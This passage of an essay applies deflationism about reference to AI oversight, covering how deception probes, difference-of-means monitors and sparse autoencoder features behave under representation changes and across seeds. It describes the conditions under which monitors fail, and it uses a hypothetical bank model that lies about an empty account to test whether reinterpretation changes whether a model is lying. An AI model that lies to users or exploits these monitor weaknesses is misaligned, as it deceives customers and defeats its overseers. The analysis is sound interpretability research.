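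The second premise, that oversight depends only on what activates a feature and what the feature does, is easier to doubt. Whether it is true is a large question, but deflationism removes one reason for doubt, which is that an overseer might also need to know what the feature refers to. If reference were a relation that explains things, an overseer who ignored it might miss something. Deflationists deny that there is such a relation, because they think the trivial schemas are a complete account of reference.

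The argument doesn't extend to every kind of uncertainty about labels. Suppose an overseer can't tell whether *w* tracks deception or talk of lying. The two hypotheses predict different activity on some inputs, such as a request to translate a liar's line from a play. The first premise is therefore false of them, and the argument doesn't show that this uncertainty is harmless.

### Can a deflationist admit indeterminacy at all?

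Some philosophers think that a deflationist is not entitled to call reference indeterminate, even harmlessly so. Stephen Leeds points out that, according to the disquotational schema, "P" refers to all the P's. If so, the word has only one extension, and a disquotationalist can make no sense of the idea that a word of our own language has several equally acceptable extensions. Leeds does allow that there may be no single best translation of another speaker's word into ours.

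Field replies in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) with an example from Robert Brandom. Mathematicians write *i* for one square root of −1 and −*i* for the other. If we exchange "*i*" and "−*i*" throughout any mathematical sentence, its truth value stays the same. The numbers 1 and −1 are not interchangeable in this way, since 1 is its own square and −1 is not. Suppose an isolated community of English speakers develops the same mathematics and calls the two roots "/" and "\". Nothing about the community's mathematics could determine whether / is *i* or −*i*, and Field concludes that there is no fact to find. It would be chauvinistic to add that our own "*i*" refers to a particular one of the roots while their symbols do not.

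Field agrees that "*i*" refers to *i*, and explains why that doesn't make its reference determinate. The word "refers" is indeterminate too, and any acceptable interpretation that assigns one of the square roots of −1 to "*i*" also interprets "refers" so that it pairs "*i*" with that root. The sentence "'*i*' refers to *i*" is therefore true on every acceptable interpretation. "'/' refers to *i*" is true on some and false on others, because nothing links the community's symbol to ours. The same reasoning applies to Quine's advice to take the home language at face value. The sentence "'Rabbit' denotes rabbits" is true, but it would be true whether or not the reference of "rabbit" was determinate, so we can't use it to decide whether the reference is determinate.

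Field concedes that this doesn't yet answer Leeds. It shows how indeterminacy in "*i*" would spread to "refers", but Leeds denies that we can make sense of the indeterminacy in "*i*" to begin with. So Field explains it without mentioning reference, in terms of how strongly a rational person should believe certain sentences. If a coin lies under a cup, you might believe to degree ½ that it shows heads and to degree ½ that it shows tails. The degrees add up to 1, because you think there is a fact and don't know it. For "/ = *i*" and "\ = *i*", Field recommends degree 0 for each, and degree 1 for the claim that one or the other is true. The ordinary laws of probability forbid this combination. Field replaces the usual equation for "or" with an inequality, in which Q stands for degree of belief:

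Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B)

In the example this gives 1 ≥ 0 + 0 − 0, which holds. In general, the sum of Q(A) and Q(not A) is a person's confidence that there is a fact about A. Someone who gives 0.3 to each is 60% confident that there is one.

Field admits that claims about determinacy could seem "suspiciously idle" if they didn't affect what people do, and he tries to show that they do. His example is the question of how many real numbers there are, which the usual axioms of set theory leave open. A mathematician whose degrees of belief in an answer and its negation add up to 1 will look for evidence about which is right. One who thinks there is no fact will consider that search misguided and find each possibility worth developing. An overseer could sort questions about a monitor in the same way. Whether the monitor will flag a faithful translation of a liar's statement is a sensible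 question that a test can answer. But a follower of Field would not run a test to find out whether *w* stands for deceptive answers or for their proxies.

Campa (2020), in *Deflationism about Reference*, doubts that degrees of belief can explain indeterminacy in general. Kilimanjaro has no sharp edge, and nothing in how people use its name settles whether it refers to a mountain with one more atom or one with one fewer. Most people have never thought about this, so nothing makes their degrees of belief depart from the ordinary laws, and Field's test would detect no indeterminacy in the name. Field could reply that he is describing an ideal thinker who overlooks nothing, but Campa answers that a name might be indeterminate whatever anyone believes. Field anticipates a version of this worry. He accepts that he has explained what it is to *regard* a sentence as indeterminate, and compares this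 with objective chance, which we also understand through its connection with our degrees of belief and can't define in other terms.

Taylor (2017), in *Deflationism and Referential Indeterminacy*, agrees with Leeds that deflationism and indeterminate reference are incompatible, but rejects Leeds's argument. According to Campa, Leeds's mistake is to move from "It is determinate that the word refers to exactly one thing" to "There is one thing to which the word determinately refers". The second doesn't follow from the first, just as it can be certain that exactly one lottery ticket will win although no ticket is certain to win.

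Taylor's own argument starts from the usual explanation of indeterminacy. More basic facts, such as causal connections or speakers' intentions, determine what a word refers to, and sometimes they rule out most candidates but leave more than one. A deflationist seems unable to give this explanation, because on the deflationist view the schema is a complete account of reference and no more basic facts underlie it. Taylor also considers whether a deflationist could derive indeterminate reference from indeterminacy about which objects are identical or which words are synonymous, and finds both attempts unsatisfactory. He concludes that deflationists must deny what seems to be an obvious and important phenomenon.

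Campa responds by separating two questions. "What is reference?" has a trivial answer, which the schema gives. "How did this name come to be connected with that part of the world?" has a long answer about history and use, and use may leave several candidates for what the name refers to. Indeterminacy belongs to the second question, so a deflationist about the first can accept the usual explanation of indeterminacy. The schema still holds within each acceptable interpretation. In one, "Kilimanjaro" refers only to the slightly larger mountain, and in another it refers only to the slightly smaller one.

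A critic could object that Campa still relies on a substantial relation between words and the world, but calls it something else. The objection has some force, but a deflationist can accept that words and features have causal histories. Field already relies on indication, which is a real relation. A deflationist must deny only that one of these relations deserves to be singled out as reference and has an explanatory role as such.

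This dispute matters little to the overseer. If Leeds and Taylor are right, deflationists have to deny that the reference of the English word "deception" is indeterminate, so they can't call its indeterminacy harmless, but the overseer then has even less to fear. Whether to pair *w* with "deception" is still a question of translation, and Leeds allows that such questions may have no best answer.

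### Actions that fail

Field recommended deflationism partly as a method. He proposed adopting it as a "working hypothesis", so that if it fails we will see more clearly where we need a richer theory (quoted in Heck 2005, *Truth and disquotation*). In *Against Disquotation*, Heck claims that we need a richer theory to explain behaviour.

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way through mazes using something like a mental map. Suppose a rat learns a maze, an experimenter changes it, and the rat then runs into a wall. On Tolman's account, the rat runs into the wall because its map shows a door there. The explanation has to mention what the map represents to be of any use.

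A disquotationalist would have to use translation to restate this explanation, because Whiskers's map is not a sentence that anyone understands. The restatement would be that Whiskers ran into the wall because "There is a door here" correctly translates part of his map. Heck objects that this makes the rat's behaviour depend on English, although rats would have run through mazes just as well if people had never existed. Leeds answers objections of this kind by comparing translation to measurement. We once defined the metre by a rod in Paris, but explanations that mention metres are not about the rod. Similarly, a translation only points to the facts that make it correct, and those facts explain the behaviour. Heck accepts the comparison but asks what those facts are.

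Field's answer is indication, and Heck argues that it gives the wrong results when beliefs are false. Suppose you systematically overestimate the height of tall objects, so you take something 6 feet 2 inches tall to be 6 feet 4. You need to get it through an opening you have just measured at 6 feet 3. The object would fit, and your belief *indicates* a height at which it would fit, since you reliably form that belief when an object is 6 feet 2. But you will act on your belief that it is 6 feet 4. Heck makes the same point with the real case of Edgar Welch, who in December 2016 drove about 350 miles to a pizzeria in Washington and opened fire because he believed it was a front for a child sex ring. His beliefs probably indicated what conspiracy websites had been posting, but what he believed about the pizzeria explains the trip.

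These cases refute the idea that indication alone explains behaviour. It is less clear that they refute Field, who also appeals to computational role. Your height estimate interacts with your measurement of the opening, so you don't push the object straight through. Field can describe that process without saying what height the estimate represents. Heck doubts that any account of computation can leave content out altogether, and the question remains open. Either way, the inputs that activate a feature may be a poor guide to what the model will do with it, so a label based only on those inputs can mislead someone monitoring the model.

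But neither the rat nor the opening gives us a reason to prefer rabbits to their proxies. If we use a proxy function to reinterpret every mark on Whiskers's map, along with the relations between the marks, the map is still accurate in exactly the same mazes and still inaccurate in the one where he hit the wall. If Heck is right, explanations of behaviour need truth conditions, and Field's deflationism about them is false. The harmlessness argument can still hold without it, provided that no explanation depends on a choice between readings with the same truth conditions, though a causal theorist of reference would dispute that condition.

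Vann McGee defends a position of this mixed kind in *Thought, thoughts, and deflationism* (2016). He argues that without truth conditions we have little hope of a scientific understanding of human speech, thought and action. But he thinks that arguments like Quine's give us reason to believe that no theory of reference richer than the deflationist one is attainable, and that deflationism about reference is "the only game in town".

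## Which changes to a network's representations leave its behaviour the same?

A proxy function changes what we take a network's numbers to stand for without changing the numbers themselves. We can also change the numbers inside a network while keeping every output the same. Changes of this second kind matter to overseers for a practical reason, which is that monitors use those numbers as input.

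The simplest change is to swap two neurons in the same layer. Suppose we exchange all the incoming and outgoing connections of neurons 5 and 9. Neuron 9 now computes what neuron 5 used to compute, and the network computes the same function as before. Roeder, Metz and Kingma use this example in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) to explain why a network's outputs can't determine its weights. A monitor that reads neuron 5 would fail after the swap, but a team that fitted a new monitor would find the same signal at neuron 9.

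### Stretching a representation

Other changes alter every number in a layer. The last layer of a language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x). The model also stores a vector g(y) for each token y that could come next. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's *logit*, a score that the model converts into a probability:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′)

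Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear transformation that another matrix can undo. Replace f(x) with Af(x) and g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where the superscript T exchanges a matrix's rows and columns and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. Then

(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y)

because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel. Every logit is the same as before, for every text and every token, and so is every probability.

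For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates and A = diag(1, 4), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 4. A⁻ᵀ divides the second coordinate by 4. If a text has the vector (0, 1) and a token has the vector (2, 8), the logit is 8. After the change, the vectors are (0, 4) and (2, 2), and the logit is still 8.

Suppose a probe for deception has the weights w = (1, 1). An input with the vector (3, 0) scores 3 and an input with the vector (0, 1) scores 1. After the change, these inputs have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4). If the overseer keeps the old weights, the scores are 3 and 4, which reverses the ranking. If the overseer converts the weights in the same way as the token vectors, to (1, 1/4), the scores are 3 and 1 again.

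Another common way to find a direction is to subtract the average vector of the honest examples from the average vector of the deceptive ones. Suppose the honest average is (1, 1) and the deceptive average is (2, 2). Their difference is (1, 1), the same as the probe. After the change, the averages are (1, 4) and (2, 8), and their difference is (1, 4). Scoring the two inputs with this new vector gives 3 and 16. A team that used this method with the same examples on both networks would find the first input more suspicious in the original network and the second far more suspicious in the changed one, although the two networks behave identically.

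The difference of means fails as a scoring vector because it is computed from activity vectors, so it stretches when they do. A scoring vector must shrink wherever the activity stretches to keep their product the same. The difference of means does work for steering, where researchers add a direction to a network's activity to change its output. Adding (1, 1) before the change has the same effect on each logit as adding (1, 4) after it, but adding (1, 1) in both networks has different effects. The harmlessness argument concerned readings that agree on the effects of every intervention, so it doesn't cover two networks that only produce the same outputs.

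### Which monitors survive

Suppose a team refits its monitor after the representation changes, using the same examples and training procedure. The monitor still works if it ranks all inputs in the same order as before.

If the representations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, a plain linear probe refitted to them gives the same scores as before, provided there are enough examples to determine its weights. The quality of the fit depends only on the scores, and the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same scores after the change as the weights w gave before it. So if w was the best fit before the change, A⁻ᵀw is the best fit after it.

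Teams often penalise large weights, which is known as regularisation, to discourage probes from fitting chance patterns. A typical penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The weights (1, 1) have a penalty of 2, but after the second coordinate is stretched fourfold, the equivalent weights (1, 1/4) have a penalty of only about 1.06. A penalised probe will therefore rely more on the stretched coordinate. Stretching also affects maximum-margin probes, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, because it changes which boundary that is.

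The change can also alter cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The change turns them into (1, 4) and (1, −4), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −15/17, or about −0.88.

If a vector is a sum of a few directions in a sparse dictionary, the transformed vector is the sum of the same directions, each transformed by A. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the transformed vectors may not find these directions. It minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, and an error in the stretched coordinate now counts sixteen times as much.

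All of this is much easier if A is a rotation, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. But a rotation disrupts monitors that read single neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neurons can make each neuron respond to several features, even though the directions stay perpendicular.

| Monitor, refitted by the same recipe | Reordering neurons | Rotation | Unequal stretching |
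|---|---|---|---|
| Best single neuron | survives | can fail | survives |
| Unpenalised probe with enough examples | survives | survives | survives |
| Difference of means | survives | survives | can fail |
| Probe with squared penalty or maximum margin | survives | survives | can fail |
| Cosine similarity to a direction | survives | survives | can fail |
| Sparse dictionary, if training finds the best one | survives | survives | can fail |

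The entry for single neurons under stretching applies when each neuron's activation is multiplied by its own positive number, as in diag(1, 4). This doesn't change the order of inputs when they are ranked by that neuron's activation.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means, δ, by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix S, which records how much the examples vary in each direction. Stretching the representations by A turns δ into Aδ and S into ASAᵀ, so S⁻¹δ becomes A⁻ᵀS⁻¹δ. This is the rule for converting a probe, so the scores stay the same. The correction works only if S has an inverse, which requires the examples to vary in every direction.

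### Fewer examples than dimensions

The training data often don't determine a single probe. Take a probe like the one described earlier, with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. The 100 vectors span at most 100 dimensions, so the weights can change in at least 8,092 perpendicular directions without altering any training score. Which of these probes training produces therefore depends on the penalty or the margin, and these depend on the coordinates.

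The two-dimensional example also shows this. Suppose there is one deceptive example, at (1, 1), and one honest example, at (0, 0), and we want the deceptive one to score 2 points higher. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all give this gap, but they give different scores to other inputs. The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1) score 3 and 1 with the first set of weights, 6 and 0 with the second, and 0 and 2 with the third. A squared penalty selects (1, 1), the shortest. After stretching, the deceptive example is at (1, 4), and the shortest weights that give the same gap are (2/17, 8/17), which point in the direction (1, 4). The scores of the two inputs are then in the ratio 3 to 16, as they were for the difference of means.

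The label on such a probe is underdetermined. The choice of coordinates determined which candidate the team found, and that choice had nothing to do with deception. With more examples that vary in the right ways, the team could rule out the other candidates, and the coordinates would matter less.

### Carrying a monitor to another model

A trained model's weights are fixed, so the coordinates of its representations don't change while it is deployed. A monitor fitted in those coordinates gives definite scores that the team can test. A difference-of-means monitor may do very well in the coordinates that training happened to produce.

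The freedom becomes a practical problem when a developer retrains a model from a different random starting point or wants to use an old monitor on a new model. Copying the old probe's weights across would be a mistake, as the scores of 3 and 4 in the example show. A better method is to run both models on the same texts and estimate a matrix B that turns the new model's vectors into the old model's. The old probe can then score an input to the new model as w·(Bf_new(x)), which is the same as using the weights Bᵀw in the new model. In the example, B is the inverse of A, and the converted weights are (1, 1/4). The method also works for a difference-of-means direction if the developer converts the old direction this way instead of computing a new one.

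All this assumes that some linear map relates the two models' vectors. If the second model represents texts in an entirely different way, no B will be accurate.

### What identical predictions guarantee

In statistics, a model is identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks aren't identifiable in this sense, because swapping neurons changes the weights but not the predictions. Roeder and colleagues prove a weaker result. If two models f and f′ of the form described above make the same predictions, then under certain conditions f′(x) = Af(x) for some invertible matrix A. Their last-layer representations can then differ only by stretching or another invertible linear change.

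The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b, after the same text. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum over all tokens, and taking logarithms gives

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

If the vectors have m coordinates, we need m pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent in both models. Writing the differences as the columns of matrices L′ and L, we get

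L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and therefore f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x)

The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on the text, so the same A works for every text. The diversity condition requires that there be enough independent differences. Meeting this condition takes at least m + 1 tokens, so the two-dimensional example would need a vocabulary of at least three.

The theorem covers only the last layer. Many monitors read a middle layer, including the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, and two models with the same predictions may have middle layers that no linear map relates. Roeder and colleagues compared layers across four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and measured how strongly the vectors of each pair of models correlated after the best linear transformations. The last layers correlated much more strongly than the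 three earlier layers tested. The models don't make identical predictions, so this suggests that the theorem is a useful approximation even when its conditions aren't exactly met. In smaller experiments on images, more training data and larger networks also brought the representations closer to a linear match.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose f(x) has three coordinates and every token's vector has the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of f(x) then adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. An equivalent model could store anything in that coordinate, or leave it out. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when a linear map relates the parts of their vectors that affect the predictions,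 in a sense they make precise. The rest can be distorted in any way, including nonlinearly. A monitor that read deception from the third coordinate could therefore work perfectly in one model and find nothing in another with the same outputs.

The paper's title refers to a more encouraging result. Suppose a linear probe on the vector of a text gives the same probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the model would give if the question "Is the text written in English?" were added to the text. If the relevant directions lie within the parts of the representation that affect the predictions, then every model with the same predictions has such a probe, so the property holds in all of these models or in none. The result would apply equally to "Is this answer deceptive?", but the probe would then match the model's output when asked that question, and a model that deceives people might well output "no".

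Networks may also resemble one another more than these theorems require. Marconato and colleagues note that plots of word vectors often show parallel lines, for example from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", even where identical predictions wouldn't guarantee them. They suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

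### Agreement on the training data

The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the equation for a text and a pair of tokens only where these have a positive probability in the data, so it implies nothing about other texts. Two models could agree on every text that occurs in training, with f′(x) = Af(x) for all of them, and still diverge when a prompt contains a string that never occurred there. Even their behaviour could differ, with one model refusing a request and the other complying. A monitor that a team carried over with the matrix B would not be guaranteed to work on such a prompt, however accurate B was on ordinary text.

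Marconato and colleagues state their theorem for models that agree on every possible sequence of tokens, and no amount of training establishes such agreement. They also explain why trained models may not agree exactly even on the data. A model with a limited number of dimensions may be unable to represent the true probabilities. And because the exponential function is never zero, a model of this form gives some probability to every sequence, including the many that never occur.

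When the tokens' vectors are nearly equal in one coordinate, a large change to that coordinate of f(x) can have little effect on the network's output. Suppose the vectors differ by at most 0.001 in the third coordinate. Changing the third coordinate of f(x) by 100 then changes the difference between any two tokens' logits by at most 0.1, and the ratio of their probabilities by at most about 10%. The score of a monitor that gives this coordinate a weight of 1 would change by 100.

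Two models that give identical outputs on every possible text can still differ in how their representations are stretched. A suitable conversion then restores all of the monitor's scores, at least for the parts of the last layer that affect predictions. If the models' outputs are only known to match on the texts examined so far, the models may behave differently on other texts, and there may be no such conversion.

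### Do sparse dictionaries agree with each other?

Stronger assumptions reduce this freedom further. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) assumes that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present in an image, generate the data, and that only a few of them are active at once. Identifiability theory then implies that a network trained to the optimum represents these variables up to a linear transformation. Under further conditions, the mathematics of sparse signals implies that one can recover the individual variables from this representation, with only their order left undetermined. Klindt and colleagues grant that the assumption about how data arise is somewhat controversial.

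Paulo and Belrose (2025) found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, that two autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different features. They varied only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If the theory described real language models, and sparse autoencoders achieved what it says is possible, the dictionaries should contain the same features in a different order. Both dictionaries describe the same network with fixed coordinates, so stretching the network's representation can't explain the disagreement.

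Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if some direction there was within about 45 degrees of its own (a cosine of at least 0.7). This is a meaningful match because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

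These figures look better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose report, but the two papers use different models, dictionary sizes and measures of agreement. Both find that the type of autoencoder matters. Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used a type that keeps only the 64 most active features for each token. An older type, which penalises the total activity of the features, produced 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones at a similar level of sparsity. But it reconstructed the network's activity less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89%. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

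Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in one dictionary span roughly the same region of the space as those in another, so they are not simply noise. The dictionaries may be using different directions to describe the same region, as two surveyors might measure one field along different axes. To test this explanation, the researchers created artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries did recover shared structure in the region those features occupied. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but the researchers don't claim that it produces all of those in GPT-2.

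The instability matters more for some monitors than for others. If a monitor relies on one unstable feature labelled "deception", training with another seed would probably produce no matching feature. A monitor that weighs many features together, like the lie detector built from 1,598 of them, is less vulnerable, because a new classifier could combine different features from the same region into a similar signal. Unstable features also tend to matter less to the network. Removing them affected its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. But this effect was averaged over ordinary text, where deception may be rare, so a feature that hardly affects average predictions could still matter in the few cases an overseer cares about.

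Features can score well on automatic descriptions without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, very few features reappeared across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An overseer can at least check for instability by training several dictionaries and comparing their features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, and these reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as ordinary ones.

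### Recovering the meaning of scrambled neurons

The comparisons so far match directions in a space that both dictionaries share. If two networks don't share coordinates, one can instead compare the relations among the neurons in each. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, asks whether such relations are enough to tell what a neuron represents. The motivation comes from theories of consciousness on which the content of an experience depends only on the state of the brain, not on how an outsider decodes it.

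Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Each network has ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron has a list of 50 incoming weights. Lässig scrambled the order of the ten neurons and then tried to work out which digit each one stood for. He computed the cosine between every pair of weight lists, which gives a table of how similar the neurons are to each other. For comparison, he averaged the tables of five networks whose neuron order he knew. He then tried all 3,628,800 orders of the scrambled neurons and chose the one whose table came closest to the average.

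| Training | Output neurons identified correctly |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% |
| Standard | 38% |
| None | 12% |
| Chance | 10% |

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, here 20% of those in the hidden layers. The networks trained with and without it recognised digits about equally well, so a network's performance doesn't determine how clearly its internal relations identify its neurons. Lässig also scrambled the 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, and trained a separate network to predict how far each pixel was from the centre of the image. The predictions explained 84% of the variance for standard training, 70% for dropout and none for untrained networks.

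With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first, which makes them as interchangeable as *i* and −*i*. Each neuron Lässig added made the pattern of similarities less symmetrical, and accuracy rose, reaching 100% with all ten.

The method depends on more than the network's behaviour. Suppose the hidden neurons set negative values to zero and pass positive values on unchanged, as is common. If we multiplied one hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 and divided its outgoing weights by 4, the network would classify every image as before. But the cosines between the output neurons would change, and enough such changes could make the match fail. The method succeeds because similar training tends to produce similar patterns of weights.

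Lässig's result counts against reassigning the digits while leaving the similarities alone. If we relabel the "3" neuron as "4", the table no longer fits. But the result doesn't supply what Quine and Putnam said was missing, a fact inside the network that determines what its parts represent, because Putnam reinterprets the relations too. For example, each digit's proxy could be the next digit, with 0 as the proxy of 9. The neuron that stood for 3s now stands for 4s, and "resembles" applies to 4s and 9s whenever it used to apply to 3s and 8s. If "3s resemble 8s more than they resemble 1s" was true before, it is still true on the new reading, and the same goes for every other sentence about the table.

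The labels in the experiment also come from outside the scrambled network. Lässig knew the order of the neurons in the five comparison networks because their training had paired each output with a digit. The method matches neurons in a new network to these neurons, whose digits were already known. The table of similarities alone can't justify the pairing of neurons with digits, though a causal theorist could justify it by pointing out that images of 3s activate the "3" neuron.

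## Would reinterpreting a model's features change whether it is deceiving or what it is aiming at?

A network reads handwriting equally well whether its neurons stand for digits or for the digits' proxies. Lying seems different because a liar's words conflict with what the liar thinks, and finding that conflict seems to require knowing what the words and thoughts are about. If nothing determines which bank account a model's internal state is about, there may be no fact about whether the model is lying about that account.

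### Lies, deception and goals

The standard definitions of lying and deceiving require beliefs and intentions, which language models may lack, but somewhat weaker definitions are enough to test the worry. A model *lies* when it asserts something that it represents as false. It *deceives* when it acts to give someone a false belief. It has a *goal* when it organises its behaviour to bring about some state of affairs. Even a thermostat may have a goal in this sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that one can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, although it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

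Deceiving involves a goal, so a model that misleads someone by accident doesn't deceive them. Deceiving doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of feints in sport.

These definitions apply to whole propositions, so a list of active concepts is not enough to apply them. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The network's attitude to the proposition also matters, because believing that an earthquake has happened is different from having an earthquake as a goal. A feature labelled "deception" could be active because the model is deceiving the user, or because it represents the user as deceiving someone else.

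### Three bank accounts

Suppose a bank uses a model to answer questions about three accounts. Account A is empty, and accounts B and C are full. The model's internal activity encodes "account A is empty", but the model tells a customer "Account A is full". On the ordinary reading, this is a lie.

The proxy construction applies directly to a lying machine, though neither Quine nor Putnam discussed one. We can make B the proxy of A, C the proxy of B, and A the proxy of C, and reinterpret "empty" and "full" to match.

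| Expression | Standard reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "account A" | A | B |
| "is empty" | A | B |
| "is full" | B and C | C and A |
| Internal state: "account A is empty" | true | true |
| Statement: "Account A is full" | false | false |

On the new reading, the internal state and the statement are both about B. The state puts B on the list for "is empty", and the statement puts it on the list for "is full". No account is on both lists, because no account is both empty and full and no two accounts share a proxy. So the state and the statement still conflict, and the model is still lying.

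The conflict doesn't depend on the actual balances. If A had been full, the new "is full" would have applied to B, and the statement would have been true. On both readings, "account A is empty" is true exactly when A is empty. Gamester and Williams note in *Radical parochialism about reference* that most current theories of what determines meaning have some way of resisting the conclusion that reference is indeterminate, but the bank's model has lied whether or not those theories succeed.

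The example fits the view of Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who accepted that reference is wildly inscrutable. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, quotes him as calling reference a construct "whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". If Davidson was right, we should expect a definition of lying to need only truth conditions.

Chalmers describes two views of propositions. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, reinterpreting the model's features leaves the content of its state unchanged. If a proposition is a structure composed of concepts, reinterpretation may change the content, and so change which lie the model is telling, but the model is lying under either interpretation.

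### What the model is aiming at

Now suppose the model can also move money, and it arranges its transfers so that account A ends up empty. On the new reading, its goal is for B to be the proxy of an empty account. The only way to achieve this is to empty A, so the model still takes A's money and leaves B alone.

The same goes for Putnam's example of cats and cherries. Putnam wrote about sentences, not goals, but we can treat a goal as the set of worlds that would satisfy it. If a robot is trying to get a cat onto a mat, describing its goal in Putnam's reinterpreted words doesn't change which worlds satisfy it, because his construction preserves the worlds in which "A cat is on a mat" is true. A robot trying to get a cherry onto a tree would have a different goal. It would look for cherries, and it could succeed even if no cat was on a mat.

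A thermostat set to 70 degrees shows the difference between reinterpreting everything and reinterpreting only the goal. Suppose we reinterpret every temperature as one ten degrees higher. The state that stood for 60 now stands for 70, the goal that stood for 70 now stands for 80, and "the temperature of the room" now refers to the room's temperature plus ten degrees. The gap between state and goal is still ten degrees, and the goal is still satisfied when the room reaches what we ordinarily call 70. But if we shift only the goal, and leave the thermostat's other states and our own words alone, we should expect the heater to be running when the room is at 75. The heater will be off, so observation refutes the partial reinterpretation.

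### Reading thoughts one way and words another

The table reinterprets the model's internal state and its statement together. Someone could instead read the internal state in the standard way and change only what the names in the model's statements refer to, so that "Account A is full" means that B is full. The model's representation of A as empty and its statement would then both be true, so the lie would disappear even though nothing in the model had changed.

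This reading removes the lie by changing the statement's truth conditions, which a complete proxy scheme never does. If the interpreter had shifted "full" along with the names, the statement would have been true exactly when A is full, and so would still have conflicted with the internal state. If contents are sets of worlds, the state and the statement can therefore be interpreted with different proxies, as long as each interpretation preserves truth conditions. If contents are structured, however, the state is now about A and the statement about B, so it is no longer obvious that the model represents what it asserts as false. Using a single scheme for both avoids this problem.

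A single scheme also makes better sense of reasoning. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2007) opens with John Campbell's remark that our reasoning depends on signs not changing their meaning from moment to moment. Suppose the model infers "the payment will fail" from "account A is empty" and "if account A is empty, the payment will fail". If we used different proxies for each sentence, the conclusion would still be true whenever the premises were, but we could no longer explain this by saying that "account A is empty" means the same thing in both premises.

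We might have a principled reason to interpret a model's states differently from its statements. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a dispute about what could give a language model's words their reference. On one view, words get their reference from an internal world model whose structure resembles the world's. On another, they get it from a chain of communication that leads from the model's use of a name, through earlier human speakers, to the thing named. Søgaard thinks both have a role, with colours a natural case for the first and proper names for the second.

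The two sources could give different referents if, for example, a filing error gave the model account B's records under the heading "account A". Suppose B is empty and the model outputs "Account A is full". The name in its answer refers to A, because that is how the bank uses it. The internal state follows B's balance, so a theorist could say that it represents B as empty and that the model has not contradicted itself. A theorist who thinks the state inherits its reference from the name will say that the model represents A as empty and is lying. These interpretations give the state different truth conditions, so the proxy argument doesn't show that the choice between them is harmless. The bank can discover the filing error by changing B's balance and seeing whether the state changes. It would still have to choose a theory of content before it could call the answer a lie, but on either theory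 it has found a model that outputs "full" when its own records read "empty".

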